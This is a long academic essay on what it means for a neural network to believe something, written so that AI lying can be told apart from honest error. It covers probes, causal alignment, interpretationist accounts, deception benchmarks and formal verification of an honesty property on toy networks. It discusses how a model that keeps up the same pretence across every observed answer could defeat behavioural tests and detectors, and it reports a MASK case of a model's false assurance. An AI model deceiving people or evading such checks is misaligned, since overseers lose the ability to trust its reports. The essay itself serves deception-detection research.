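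At the layer that copies the inputs, non-linear alignments match both models perfectly, so a causal test there can't determine whether the network's "belief" is that a and b agree or that all three inputs do. The story we told about the inputs is why we may find it more natural to call s a motive than to call the majority sign one.

False beliefs make the choice of model harder. Suppose we change Stepwise only so that c is −1 when a and b are both −1. One could say that on such inputs, the network falsely believes that a and b differ. The model with B = ab makes wrong predictions whenever the source has a = b = −1, so its IIA is 75%. But a model in which B is +1 only when a and b are both +1 has an IIA of 100%, and under that model the network has a true belief about a different proposition.

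Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, raise this problem for representation in general. If a network matches an algorithm except on a few inputs, one can usually write those exceptions into a new algorithm that matches perfectly. Nothing then counts as misrepresentation unless there is a reason to prefer the less accurate model. They suggest that the less accurate model might be simpler, or that the larger system might treat the exceptional outputs as errors and tend to correct them. A definition of belief that always chose the model with the highest IIA would tend not to count a network's false beliefs as false. If the definition instead required B to equal the truth on every input, it would treat false beliefs as mismatches between the network and the model. The causal model has to allow B to be wrong on some inputs, and IIA alone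 doesn't determine which ones.

### The older argument about rocks and computers

Philosophers had already faced a similar problem in defining computation. On an early account, a physical system implements a program if one can map the system's states to the program's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If nothing restricts the mapping, one can label those states as the successive states of a word processor, so the rock counts as running the program.

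David Chalmers replied that implementation requires more structure. Each part of a computational state must correspond to a distinct part of the physical system. The causal relations among those physical parts must also match the relations in the program, even for states the system could have been in but wasn't. The labels on the rock fail this test because they describe only what the rock happened to do.

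Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument because its alignments satisfy causal requirements of this kind. The alignments give correct results for every swap, and each variable can be changed without affecting the others. Chalmers's requirement of distinct parts would still exclude these alignments if "part" meant a group of individual neurons. But that meaning would also rule out the tiny "and" network, where each hidden unit mixes both inputs, and the equality network, where the original DAS researchers found no perfect match without a rotation. If the definition instead counts re-encoded coordinates as parts, it must include some other condition to exclude the coordinates in the proof, each of which encodes the entire activation.

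The theorem is narrower than Putnam and Searle's similar claim that almost any object implements almost any computation, because it covers only networks that already solve the task. A rock doesn't output sab, so the theorem gives no reason to think it has beliefs about whether a and b agree. But the theorem does trivialize the claim that a network reaches its answers in one way and not another, which undermines the definition because a liar and an honestly mistaken speaker can give the same answers.

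Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the unrestricted notion as a minimal account of implementation. They argue that even a strange alignment is enough if the aim is only to control one network on a fixed set of inputs. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. They discuss a circuit that computes one intermediate comparison and the final answer directly. One can re-encode it as a circuit that makes both comparisons first, much as (a, b, s) becomes (a, ab, s). Many people feel that the circuit does not really make the second comparison. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

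A good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, a child might judge whether two shapes and two faces match in the same way by comparing each pair first. If that is how she does it, she should also manage with arrows pointing up or down. An alignment that relies on coordinates the network doesn't use gives no reason to expect its predictions to hold in new cases. In 2025, by contrast, Jing Huang and colleagues used linear alignments to help predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

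They also argue that the maps in the theorem are very hard to find, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object and of the untrained model tested on new names, but in most of the other experiments reversible networks did learn maps with high IIA. Difficulty alone therefore can't exclude the unwanted alignments, and prediction on new inputs is the better criterion.

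They expect the right restrictions on maps to depend on the kind of system, the kind of task, and what the researcher wants to explain. Two researchers with different aims could then give different verdicts on the same network without either being wrong. A definition could avoid this by fixing one aim in advance, such as predicting what the network will report about new subjects when its motive changes. Whether an alignment achieves that aim is a fact about the network, but the definition's author still has to choose the subjects.

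## Accounts of belief that need no decoder

Several philosophical and economic accounts define belief by what a subject does or would do. An interpreter using them does not need to choose a decoder family or alignment map, but must make other choices, which may do just as much to determine what the subject is said to believe.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares having a belief to having a personality trait. To be hot-tempered is to have tendencies such as getting angry at minor provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. Likewise, someone who believes there is beer in her fridge tends to say so when asked, to look there when she wants a beer, and to feel surprised if she finds none. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of tendencies a dispositional stereotype. To believe P is to match the stereotype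 for P closely enough, so a belief has the content P because people associate those tendencies with believing P. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient.

The tendencies show only if nothing interferes. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but deny it because he doesn't want to share. Schwitzgebel excuses the denial because Joe would match the stereotype again once he no longer risked having to share. But Schwitzgebel doubts that any general rule separates excused exceptions from real signs of disbelief, and he leaves the question to judgment. This is a problem for anyone trying to detect lies, because the dispute is often about whether to excuse a false statement.

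Internal structure has no role of its own in this account. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel says that on purely behavioural views, even a solid balsa-wood object would share a person's beliefs if it would always act as she does. His own view also counts conscious experiences, so a being without any could be at most a borderline believer. For AI systems, whose consciousness is in doubt, he proposes the term "belief*", which does not require conscious experience.

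### Belief as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, a system has those beliefs if the method predicts its behaviour well.

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings, and has to work out the speaker's beliefs, desires and language together. If the speaker accepts a sentence when it rains, she might believe that it is raining and mean "it is raining", or believe that it is dry and mean "it is dry". Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer the interpretation that makes most of the speaker's beliefs true and consistent. For Dennett and Davidson, the best overall interpretation determines what a belief is about,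 and internal structure matters only through its effects on behaviour.

David Lewis gave the interpreter more information. In his 1974 version, as Chalmers recounts it, the interpreter is given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain, and has to "solve for the rest". Lewis required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him reasons for what he does, and that they resemble those we would have had if we had lived his history. He thought that if two different solutions ever met every known constraint perfectly, there must be other constraints that interpreters had not yet found.

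### Credences recovered from preferences

Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, showed how to calculate a person's credences from her choices. Suppose she is indifferent between receiving A for certain and a gamble that pays B if p is true and C if it is false. Then

credence in p = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

where u is how much she values each prize. If the values of A, B and C are 40, 100 and 0, her credence in p is 0.4. To measure the values without already knowing her credences, Ramsey first looked for a proposition that she doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not. She reveals one by preferring B to C but not minding whether a bet pays B if the proposition is true and C if it is false, or the reverse.

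Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected value relative to exactly one set of credences. Her preferences alone determine these credences, regardless of what else is happening inside her.

The uniqueness depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whatever turns out to be true. For instance, a doctor who is only just willing to screen a patient might think there is a 20% chance of disease and regard a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. She might equally think the chance is 50% and regard the two errors as equally bad. If we are allowed to rescale how much everything matters to her when the patient is ill, both descriptions fit all her choices.

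### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test whether a single degree of belief can explain many different answers from a model. They use 500 cases in each of three domains. Depending on the domain, the unknown fact is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average.

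They asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely the fact was, and one was about what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also called for a decision, but gave a probability threshold, betting odds or costs of error. These twelve came in sets that should lead to the same choice, such as an instruction to act if the probability is at least 20%, a bet that wins four points or loses one, and a statement that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

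Let z be the model's degree of belief in one case. For each yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

log(Pr(yes) / Pr(no)) = α_j + β_j · log(z / (1 − z)), with β_j > 0

Each question j has its own constants α_j and β_j, while z is the same for all 16 answers. To fix the scale of z, they assumed that the model's numerical probability report equals z on average. They estimated the constants from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the probability reports to predict the decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the reports.

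Decision theory gives two tests for z. First, a higher z must make the action more likely, so β_j must be positive. Second, z must include all the information about the fact that the model's decisions reflect. If a model screened sick patients more often than healthy ones with the same z, it would be using information missing from z. In highly capable models, the average relative violation of this second condition was below 5%.

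The nine models were three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. The most capable models had the following results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly | 80–95% |
| Variation in the answers that the predictions explain | 60–90% |
| AUROC for kinds of decision or domains not used in fitting | Close to 1 |
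| Share of predictive performance from the numerical report alone | Over 90% |

Predictions were much worse for less capable models, whose choices also depended on how a problem was worded. These models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. The researchers kept only cases in which all 16 answers were readable, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama.

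Smolin and Wilder also asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about a case five times, then sampled five probability reports after each passage. About half the variation in a model's reports on the same case depended on which passage came before. It may therefore make sense to attribute some beliefs to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

The results are good evidence that capable models answer as if they held stable degrees of belief. Smolin and Wilder explicitly leave open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

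The method can also miss a consistent lie. If a model decided according to one probability and reported the opposite, its answers would fit the equation badly and it would look incoherent. But if it kept up the same pretence in all 16 answers, it could pass every test, and z would measure the pretence.

### Obstacles to labelling what a model believes

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda adopt Dennett's approach to belief. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. An explicit internal representation might be enough for belief, but they don't require one. They argue that testing a deception detector requires examples in which the model's beliefs and intentions are already known, and that researchers don't yet have suitable ones.

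If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often infer what it believes. This works for animals because we can be fairly sure they want things like food and safety. We are much less sure what a language model wants. In an ordinary conversation, it also acts only by making statements, so an interpreter has no other behavior to compare with its words.

Role-play makes labelling harder. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents and has the President ask whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that they were, but wrote its answer as a scene that described its own posture and expression. MASK would count this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts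 much less plausible than prompts from real users. They acknowledge that the question itself may have aroused suspicion, so the ratings don't show what the models assumed while answering the original prompts.

A prompt can also change what a model believes instead of making it lie. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. But after MASK prompts, telling models to stop role-playing almost always worked. If telling Gemini that it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

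Researchers who train a model to hold a known false belief must still check whether the training worked. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda see more promise in models that act as agents, because an agent's actions, such as writing and running code, may contradict what it says.

### Propositional attitudes inside the network

Chalmers wants to find beliefs in a network's internals but uses some of the interpretationists' constraints to identify them. He calls the project propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is to build a thought log, a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

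The evidence for such a log includes the network's weights, activations, behaviour and training history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers thinks that a state's content probably depends on both the information it carries and how the system uses it. One principle about use is that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. He thinks some version of this link between belief, desire and action is part of what it is to believe and desire.

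This approach still needs a way to get from activations to propositions, and Chalmers finds none of the current methods adequate. Probes don't obviously extend to goals. Editing a model can make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the edited model may still fail to name it when asked about a tower in Rome. A model's written reasoning can misdescribe how it reached its answer.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an objection that goes back to W. V. Quine and Davidson. Interpretationism holds that a system's attitudes are whichever ones best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, but incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. A thought log would then depend partly on the choices of the person compiling it. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter constraints. Chalmers accepts that theories based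 on use alone often leave content unsettled, which is one reason he also appeals to information. In Stepwise, information distinguishes c from s.

### What the interpreter chooses

The choice of prompts affects which beliefs an interpreter finds, as Gemini's answers about its identity show. An interpreter must also decide how beliefs may lead to answers. Smolin and Wilder point out that without limits on this relation, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, one could write a model's 13 yes-or-no decisions as the first 13 binary digits of a number z and let each decision depend only on its own digit. This "belief" would reproduce all 13 decisions, however incoherent they were. Allowing every possible decoder creates the same problem.

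In their experiment, though, relaxing the restriction did not improve the predictions. They tried giving z two dimensions and letting each answer depend on z through a more flexible increasing curve. This is some evidence that the simple description fits the models well. The requirement that a stronger belief make an action more likely still comes from decision theory, and the scale of z still comes from the assumption about reports.

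Standards of charity and simplicity can also decide the result. Each of the following interpretations predicts all eight outputs of Stepwise and Direct.

| Interpretation | Belief about Y | Aim | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional liar | Y | Tell the truth when s = +1 and lie when s = −1 | 100% |
| Honest but often mistaken | sY | Always tell the truth | 50% |
| Constant liar | −sY | Always lie | 50% |

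The principle of charity favours the interpretation of the network as an occasional liar, because its beliefs are then always true. A preference for simple aims favours either of the other interpretations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that some indeterminacy may remain. For example, someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about where in the home it is, such as on the bed or in a coat pocket. Such vagueness is usually harmless, but here the interpretations differ on whether the network is lying.

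### Must networks with the same outputs have the same beliefs?

Dennett's, Davidson's, Ramsey's and Savage's accounts must attribute the same beliefs, if any, to Stepwise and Direct, because the two networks give the same output on every input. The same is true of belief*. Lewis's and Chalmers's accounts could distinguish the two networks, since they allow evidence from inside a network.

Schwitzgebel would see treating them alike as a merit. He argues that we care about people's beliefs because we care what they will do, feel and infer. Suppose Trina and Jordan are alike in all these respects but have different internal architectures, and a philosopher insists that only Trina has beliefs. We would need a new word for what they have in common, and for most purposes that word would be more useful than "belief". A similar argument applies to safety, since two models that would act identically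 in every situation are equally dangerous.

Behavioural accounts are also less sensitive to tiny changes in a network. The 1% change to two of Direct's weights greatly increased both its linear V-information and its best possible interchange accuracy, but barely changed its outputs. Such a small change seems unlikely to give the network a new belief.

Probes could still be useful under these accounts. Nobody can test a language model on every input, and a probe might help predict its behavior on untested ones. The probe's output would then be evidence of a belief without defining it, and researchers could choose whichever decoder predicted best.

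The case for calling it a defect is that a definition of belief was supposed to help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake when the words are the same. Chalmers, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), says most philosophers don't think the right kind of behaviour is sufficient for belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe an impossibly large table that stores a language model's response to every input. If we judge deception by behaviour, some of the stored responses may count as deceptive, but the table presumably contains nothing that a detector of internal states could use to identify them.

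The difference between Stepwise and Direct could also matter to an engineer who suspects a network is lying and wants to recover the truth from it. With a new linear output layer, she could always recover Y from Stepwise's first hidden layer, but not from Direct's hidden layer. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the altered networks are new systems with new dispositions. That reply is consistent, but it means the engineer needs something other than the behavioural view's notion of belief to learn which network she can recover the truth from.

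The three interpretations show that behaviour may not be enough to determine what even one network believes. A language model gives an interpreter more evidence, because it can do much more than output +1 or −1. But the difficulty remains if the model acts on the same pretence wherever an interpreter can observe it.

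## Decoder-based belief as a formal specification

A specification of honesty would state what a network must never do, precisely enough for software to check whether a network complies. The rule "it never asserts the opposite of what it believes" needs a definition of "believes" before software can check it. A decoder can replace that word with a number that anyone can compute.

### What the belief term must provide

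Whatever replaces "believes" has to meet five requirements.

1. It gives a definite verdict on every input. The network believes p, believes not-p, or believes neither.
2. It has a stated domain of inputs and propositions.
3. Someone can check it by a fixed procedure, without relying on judgment.
4. Its verdict survives changes to the network that don't matter, such as storing the same numbers in different units.
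5. There is a reason to think that what it picks out is belief.

Fixing a decoder, a layer, a threshold and a set of inputs satisfies the first three requirements but leaves the last two open. A definition can satisfy those three and still have nothing to do with belief. For example, we could say that a network believes p whenever the input has an even number of letters, which is definite, easy to check and unaffected by any change to the network.

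### Belief in definitions of deception

Formal definitions of deception need a belief term too. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed the same year. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false; and
- S does not believe φ.

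Belief appears twice, once for each agent. Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour alone. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

One of the paper's examples is a game in which S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which it is and either defends or retreats. T sees only this choice and wants to attack only if S is weak. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. When S is weak, T therefore falsely believes that S is strong, and S has deceived T.

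S meets the last condition because it would defend whatever its type, so it does not believe that it is strong. Under the same definition of belief, it does not believe that it is weak either, even though it has just observed that it is. The last condition still gives the right result, because it requires only that S lack the belief it induces in T. S would not violate a rule against asserting the opposite of what one believes.

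The game is so small that Sahbane and colleagues can easily check the definition by going through every possible setting. They warn that this may become intractable in larger problems.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, define LLM deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain "a belief that the LLM itself considers false". They too infer what the model considers false from its behaviour. They give a model a list of who can contact whom, ask whether a message could pass along a long chain of people, and then ask an easier question that depends on the same crucial fact. They treat the second answer as the model's belief. Their score for deceptive behaviour is the probability that the model gets the harder question wrong and the easier one right.

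Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also get a high score by guessing at questions that are too hard for it. They therefore combine this score with another, which measures whether the errors consistently favour one kind of answer. A flaw in the model's reasoning could also cause a consistent bias, so the combined evidence depends on the assumption that the model drew the right conclusion and withheld it. A decoder might test that assumption if it read the model's beliefs.

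### The honesty property

For a proposition p, a region R of inputs, and a decoder d that reads layer L, we can write the property as follows:

> For no input x in R is d(h_L(x)) ≥ τ while the network's output on x asserts not-p.

A second copy of the property, with p and not-p exchanged, covers the opposite case. The specification must also define "asserts". If the network answers yes-or-no questions, we can say it asserts not-p when it scores "no" higher than "yes". Free text would need another classifier, which would make its own errors.

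This property leaves out intention and audience, so a network that wrote a lying character's dialogue could violate it. It also permits a network to assert things it has no belief about.

Suppose d is a linear probe with a logistic output and τ is 0.9. The logistic curve reaches 0.9 when its input is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The condition d(h_L(x)) ≥ 0.9 therefore amounts to z ≥ 2.2, where

z = w·h_L(x) + b

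This is a weighted sum of the network's own units, so we can add z to the network as one more output. If later layers lie in between, two extra units in each can carry z forward, because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z. The question is then whether some x in R gives

z ≥ 2.2 and score("no") > score("yes")

If no such x exists, the network has the property. A perceptron decoder with ReLU units would also add its hidden units, but the question would be the same kind.

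Researchers in neural-network verification already study questions of this form. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the general problem as showing that no input in a given set makes the network produce an output from a given unsafe set.

Researchers also commonly extend a network to express a property. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a test on an aircraft taxiing controller. The test's designers added a connection from input to output and another linear layer, because the property compared the input with the output. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lets a property refer to separate specification networks, one of which could be a probe.

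Even an exact property can have borderline cases because computers round numbers. An input whose z is almost exactly 2.2 might violate the property on one machine and not on another. The 2026 competition put a counterexample in a separate category if its outputs met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

### How hard the property is to check

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. So a proposed input is easy to check by running the network, but no known method finds a suitable one quickly in every case.

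The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for many variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true item out of three. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

y = 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if any of the three items is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the y's for all n clauses. Asking whether its output can equal n is then the same as asking whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

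Fixing the probe in advance doesn't generally make honesty easier to verify. If the decoder always outputs p, the honesty property requires only that the network never assert not-p, and verifying this can be as hard as any other verification question.

The difficulty comes from the relus. Once we know which relus are active (have a positive input), the network is linear, but n relus allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verifiers try to avoid checking every combination by calculating bounds. Suppose Stepwise's inputs a and s lie between 0.8 and 1.2, b lies between −1.2 and −0.8, and a positive output stands for the claim that a and b agree. The decoder reads c, which is negative here, so a positive output would violate the property.

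The sum a + b lies between −0.4 and 0.4. A quick method bounds relu(a + b) and relu(−a − b) separately, each by 0.4, and adds the bounds to get a limit of 0.8 on |a + b|. The true limit is 0.4, because the two relus can't both be positive. Using the same shortcut at the next stage, the method can show only that the output is at most 0.2, so it can't rule out a violation. If it treats a + b ≥ 0 and a + b < 0 as separate cases, the limit falls to −0.2 in both, which proves that no violation exists in this region. A verifier that never makes such splits is sound but incomplete, which means its proofs are correct but it can fail to prove a true property.

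Katz and colleagues applied their method to 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10–20 hidden units. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about these collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

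Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The same competition included two vision transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties of these models within the limit of 100 seconds per property. Its developers had proposed this test, though, and had left out the properties that a simple method could easily prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. But the test contains few false properties that would expose a faulty proof, and the competition marked ten of ACT's answers on other tests as incorrect.

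The annual competition is growing, with eight teams entered in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and thirteen tools ranked in 2026. Verification of language models has covered much less of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated guaranteed bounds for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but only for attention in its first two layers and on five text samples. Verifying an honesty property of a language model would require bounds that hold from the input through the probe's layer to the answer.

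The region R is a further difficulty because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, so R needs a structure that lets a verifier check many inputs at once.

One test in the 2026 competition handles this by converting a sentence and its paraphrases into vectors and taking the smallest box that contains them all. The two best tools settled all 1,080 questions of this kind, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. They were checking a classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that produced the vectors. To verify honesty, one could draw such a box around activations at the probe's layer and verify the layers after it. A proof would cover every text whose activation lies in the box, but a violation might involve an activation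 that no text produces.

### Verdicts on Stepwise and Direct

Stepwise and Direct are small enough to check completely. Let Y = +1 be the proposition that a and b agree, and let R contain the four inputs with s = −1, where both networks output the opposite of Y. The decoder reads whichever layer, including the input, carries the most V-information about Y. We say a network has a belief about Y only if that layer carries at least 0.9 bits of it.

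With linear decoders, Stepwise passes this threshold because its best layer carries 1 bit, while Direct fails because its best layer carries only 0.31 bits. Stepwise is therefore dishonest on all four inputs, and Direct has no belief to contradict. If we allow any function as a decoder, Y can be read from the input of either network, so both are dishonest.

The verdict on Direct also depends on other details of the specification. The table shows how many of the four reports count as dishonest. In the second and third rows, there is no minimum amount of information, and the decoder only has to give its verdict a probability of at least τ.

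| Rule for reading a belief about Y | Stepwise | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoders, 0.9 bits over all eight inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Linear decoders, τ = 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| Linear decoders, τ = 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Linear decoders, 0.9 bits over the four inputs with s = −1 | 4 | 4 |
| All functions, 0.9 bits over all eight inputs | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, the dishonest report comes from the input where a, b and s are all −1. Direct's total T is then −3, which occurs only when Y is +1, so the best linear decoder assigns a probability close to 1 to a and b agreeing, but Direct reports that they differ. The rule of 0.9 bits doesn't exclude this case because it applies to the average over all inputs.

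With τ = 0.6, the decoder also gives an answer when T is 1 or −1, and it is right in two out of three such cases. This rule would classify Direct's report as dishonest when a = b = −1 and s = +1, even though the report is then true.

The fourth row differs from the first only in the inputs we use to fit the decoder and measure the information. When s is fixed, a linear decoder can perfectly recover Y from Direct's hidden layer. A specification therefore has to state both which inputs determine the decoder and which inputs the honesty property covers. In this example, assuming that the two sets of inputs are the same reverses the verdict.

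The last row shows a general fault of unrestricted decoders: with them, a network counts as believing everything its input implies. Suppose a network multiplies two ten-digit numbers and gets one digit wrong. The input determines the correct product, so some function of the input gives it, and the network would count as having lied about the product. A network could then make honest mistakes only about matters its input leaves open. The behavioural definition of belief from Ward and colleagues also treats the two networks alike. When a and b agree, both networks count as believing that a equals b, because both would give a different output if a and b differed.

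### Stipulating the decoder

The simplest solution is to name one decoder in the specification. Whether a network meets the specification is then an ordinary verification question with a definite answer, but there is no assurance that the decoder's output reflects what the network believes.

The verdict may also change when we rescale the network's hidden units without changing any of its outputs. Stepwise computes c by adding two hidden units and subtracting 1. Suppose we divide those two units by 100 and multiply their outgoing weights by 100. A decoder with the old weights now gives −0.98 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ, so it always outputs "differ". The network would then be classified as honest when it falsely says that a and b differ, and as lying when it correctly says that they agree.

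To avoid this, the specification could state how to fit the decoder instead of fixing its weights. Its author would then have to choose the data and deal with all the problems that labels bring. For example, a decoder for what the labeller would conclude may fit the data as well as a decoder for the truth. Training a network against any specified decoder can also change what that decoder measures.

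Stipulation is normal elsewhere in verification. For example, a classifier is robust within a distance ε of an image if changing each pixel value by at most ε never changes its answer. Researchers don't regard any one value of ε as the true one, and the choice makes a large difference. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier trained for ε = 2/255 that is provably right on 66% of test images, and another of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 that is provably right on 35%.

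But people who disagree about ε can still agree on what it measures. A small enough change to the pixels makes no difference to what a person sees, so it shouldn't change the classifier's answer. A larger ε is also a stricter requirement, because robustness within 8/255 of an image implies robustness within 2/255. Decoders can't be ordered by strictness in this way, and replacing one with another may turn a requirement about truth into one about popular opinion without the specification's author noticing.

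A proof about a stipulated decoder can still be valuable. It would formally guarantee that the network never outputs "no" when z is at least 2.2, and independent but informal evidence might show that z is a good guide to what the network takes to be true.

### Using the network's own reader

The specification could instead require the decoder to read the activation the way the network's later layers do. In Stepwise, the next stage reads c and either keeps or reverses its sign, so a decoder for c qualifies. No part of Direct reads Y, so Direct has no belief about it. This approach gives the best reason to think the decoded state is a belief, because the state has some of the effects a belief would have.

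A verifier could also check this kind of use. For Stepwise, we would build a combined network that takes a and b from one input and s from another, and verify that its output always equals the first input's Y times the second input's s. Verifiers already handle some properties that compare two inputs. For example, one test in the 2026 competition includes the requirement that a larger input produce a larger output.

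The drawback is that somebody has to identify the reader. In a language model, many attention heads and small networks read the same activation, and they may read it differently. The architectural bottleneck principle doesn't solve this, because it lets the experimenter retrain the reader's weights, and a retrained reader could compute Y from Direct's input. Requiring that swaps have the right effects isn't enough either, because some alignment map achieves this for almost any network that solves the task, so the specification would still have to limit the permitted maps.

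### Requiring invariance

A definition could meet the fourth requirement directly by stipulating that the verdict stays the same under any change to the network that doesn't matter, but it would have to specify which changes those are. Rescaling a layer and reordering its units are easy cases. If the list included every change that preserves the outputs, Stepwise and Direct would have to get the same verdict, because such a change could turn one into the other, and honesty would then depend on behaviour alone.

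Invariance under affine changes is a compromise between these extremes, but it doesn't determine the degree of the polynomials. With degree 1, only Stepwise is dishonest. With degree 2, both Stepwise and Direct are dishonest, because a decoder can compute ab at the input.

Affine invariance also does not make the definition robust to small changes in the weights. Under the 0.9-bit rule, the 1% change to two of Direct's weights would take Direct from having no belief about Y to lying about Y whenever s = −1.

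### Requiring agreement among decoders

If several decoders seem equally good, we could count only the verdicts on which they all agree. Philosophers treat vague words in a similar way when they say that a man is definitely tall if he counts as tall on every reasonable way of drawing the line. The property becomes:

> For no input x in R does every admissible decoder read p while the network's output on x asserts not-p.

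The specification is no harder to write for a finite list of decoders than for a single one. Each decoder adds one output unit, and a violation requires all these units to pass their thresholds at once. Finding a violation would then not depend on an arbitrary choice of decoder from the list.

The criterion still depends on which decoders we admit. If we admitted one that never read p, no network could violate the property. A natural standard for admitting a decoder is perfect accuracy on cases where we trust the network to be honest. For Stepwise, these are the cases with s = +1, and the following linear decoders all meet the standard.

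| Decoder | Reading when s = +1 | Reading when s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| c | Correct | Correct |
| c + s − 1 | Correct | Always "differ" |
| c − s + 1 | Correct | Always "agree" |

When s = −1, the last two decoders always contradict each other, so the decoders are never unanimous. The criterion therefore can't be applied in exactly the cases where the network misreports, and it never classifies Stepwise as dishonest. The same could happen with a real model, since two of Jayabahu's probes were perfectly accurate on honest conversations and gave nearly opposite results on deceptive ones.

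Adding dishonest cases to the standard would exclude the last two decoders, but we would need to know what the network believed in those cases. Even then, decoders that meet the standard may disagree on new inputs. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 entries and we admit every linear decoder that classifies 1,000 labelled sentences correctly. Some directions in activation space are perpendicular to all the differences among the labelled activations. We can add any multiple of such a direction to a decoder's weights and adjust its constant without changing its verdicts on the labelled sentences. But a new sentence's activations will almost always differ from the labelled ones along some of these directions, so adding a large enough multiple can reverse the decoder's verdict on that sentence.

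For almost every new sentence, then, some admissible decoders would classify it as true and others as false. A cap on the weights would exclude the most extreme decoders, so the remaining ones could agree on some sentences. The size of the cap would determine which ones.
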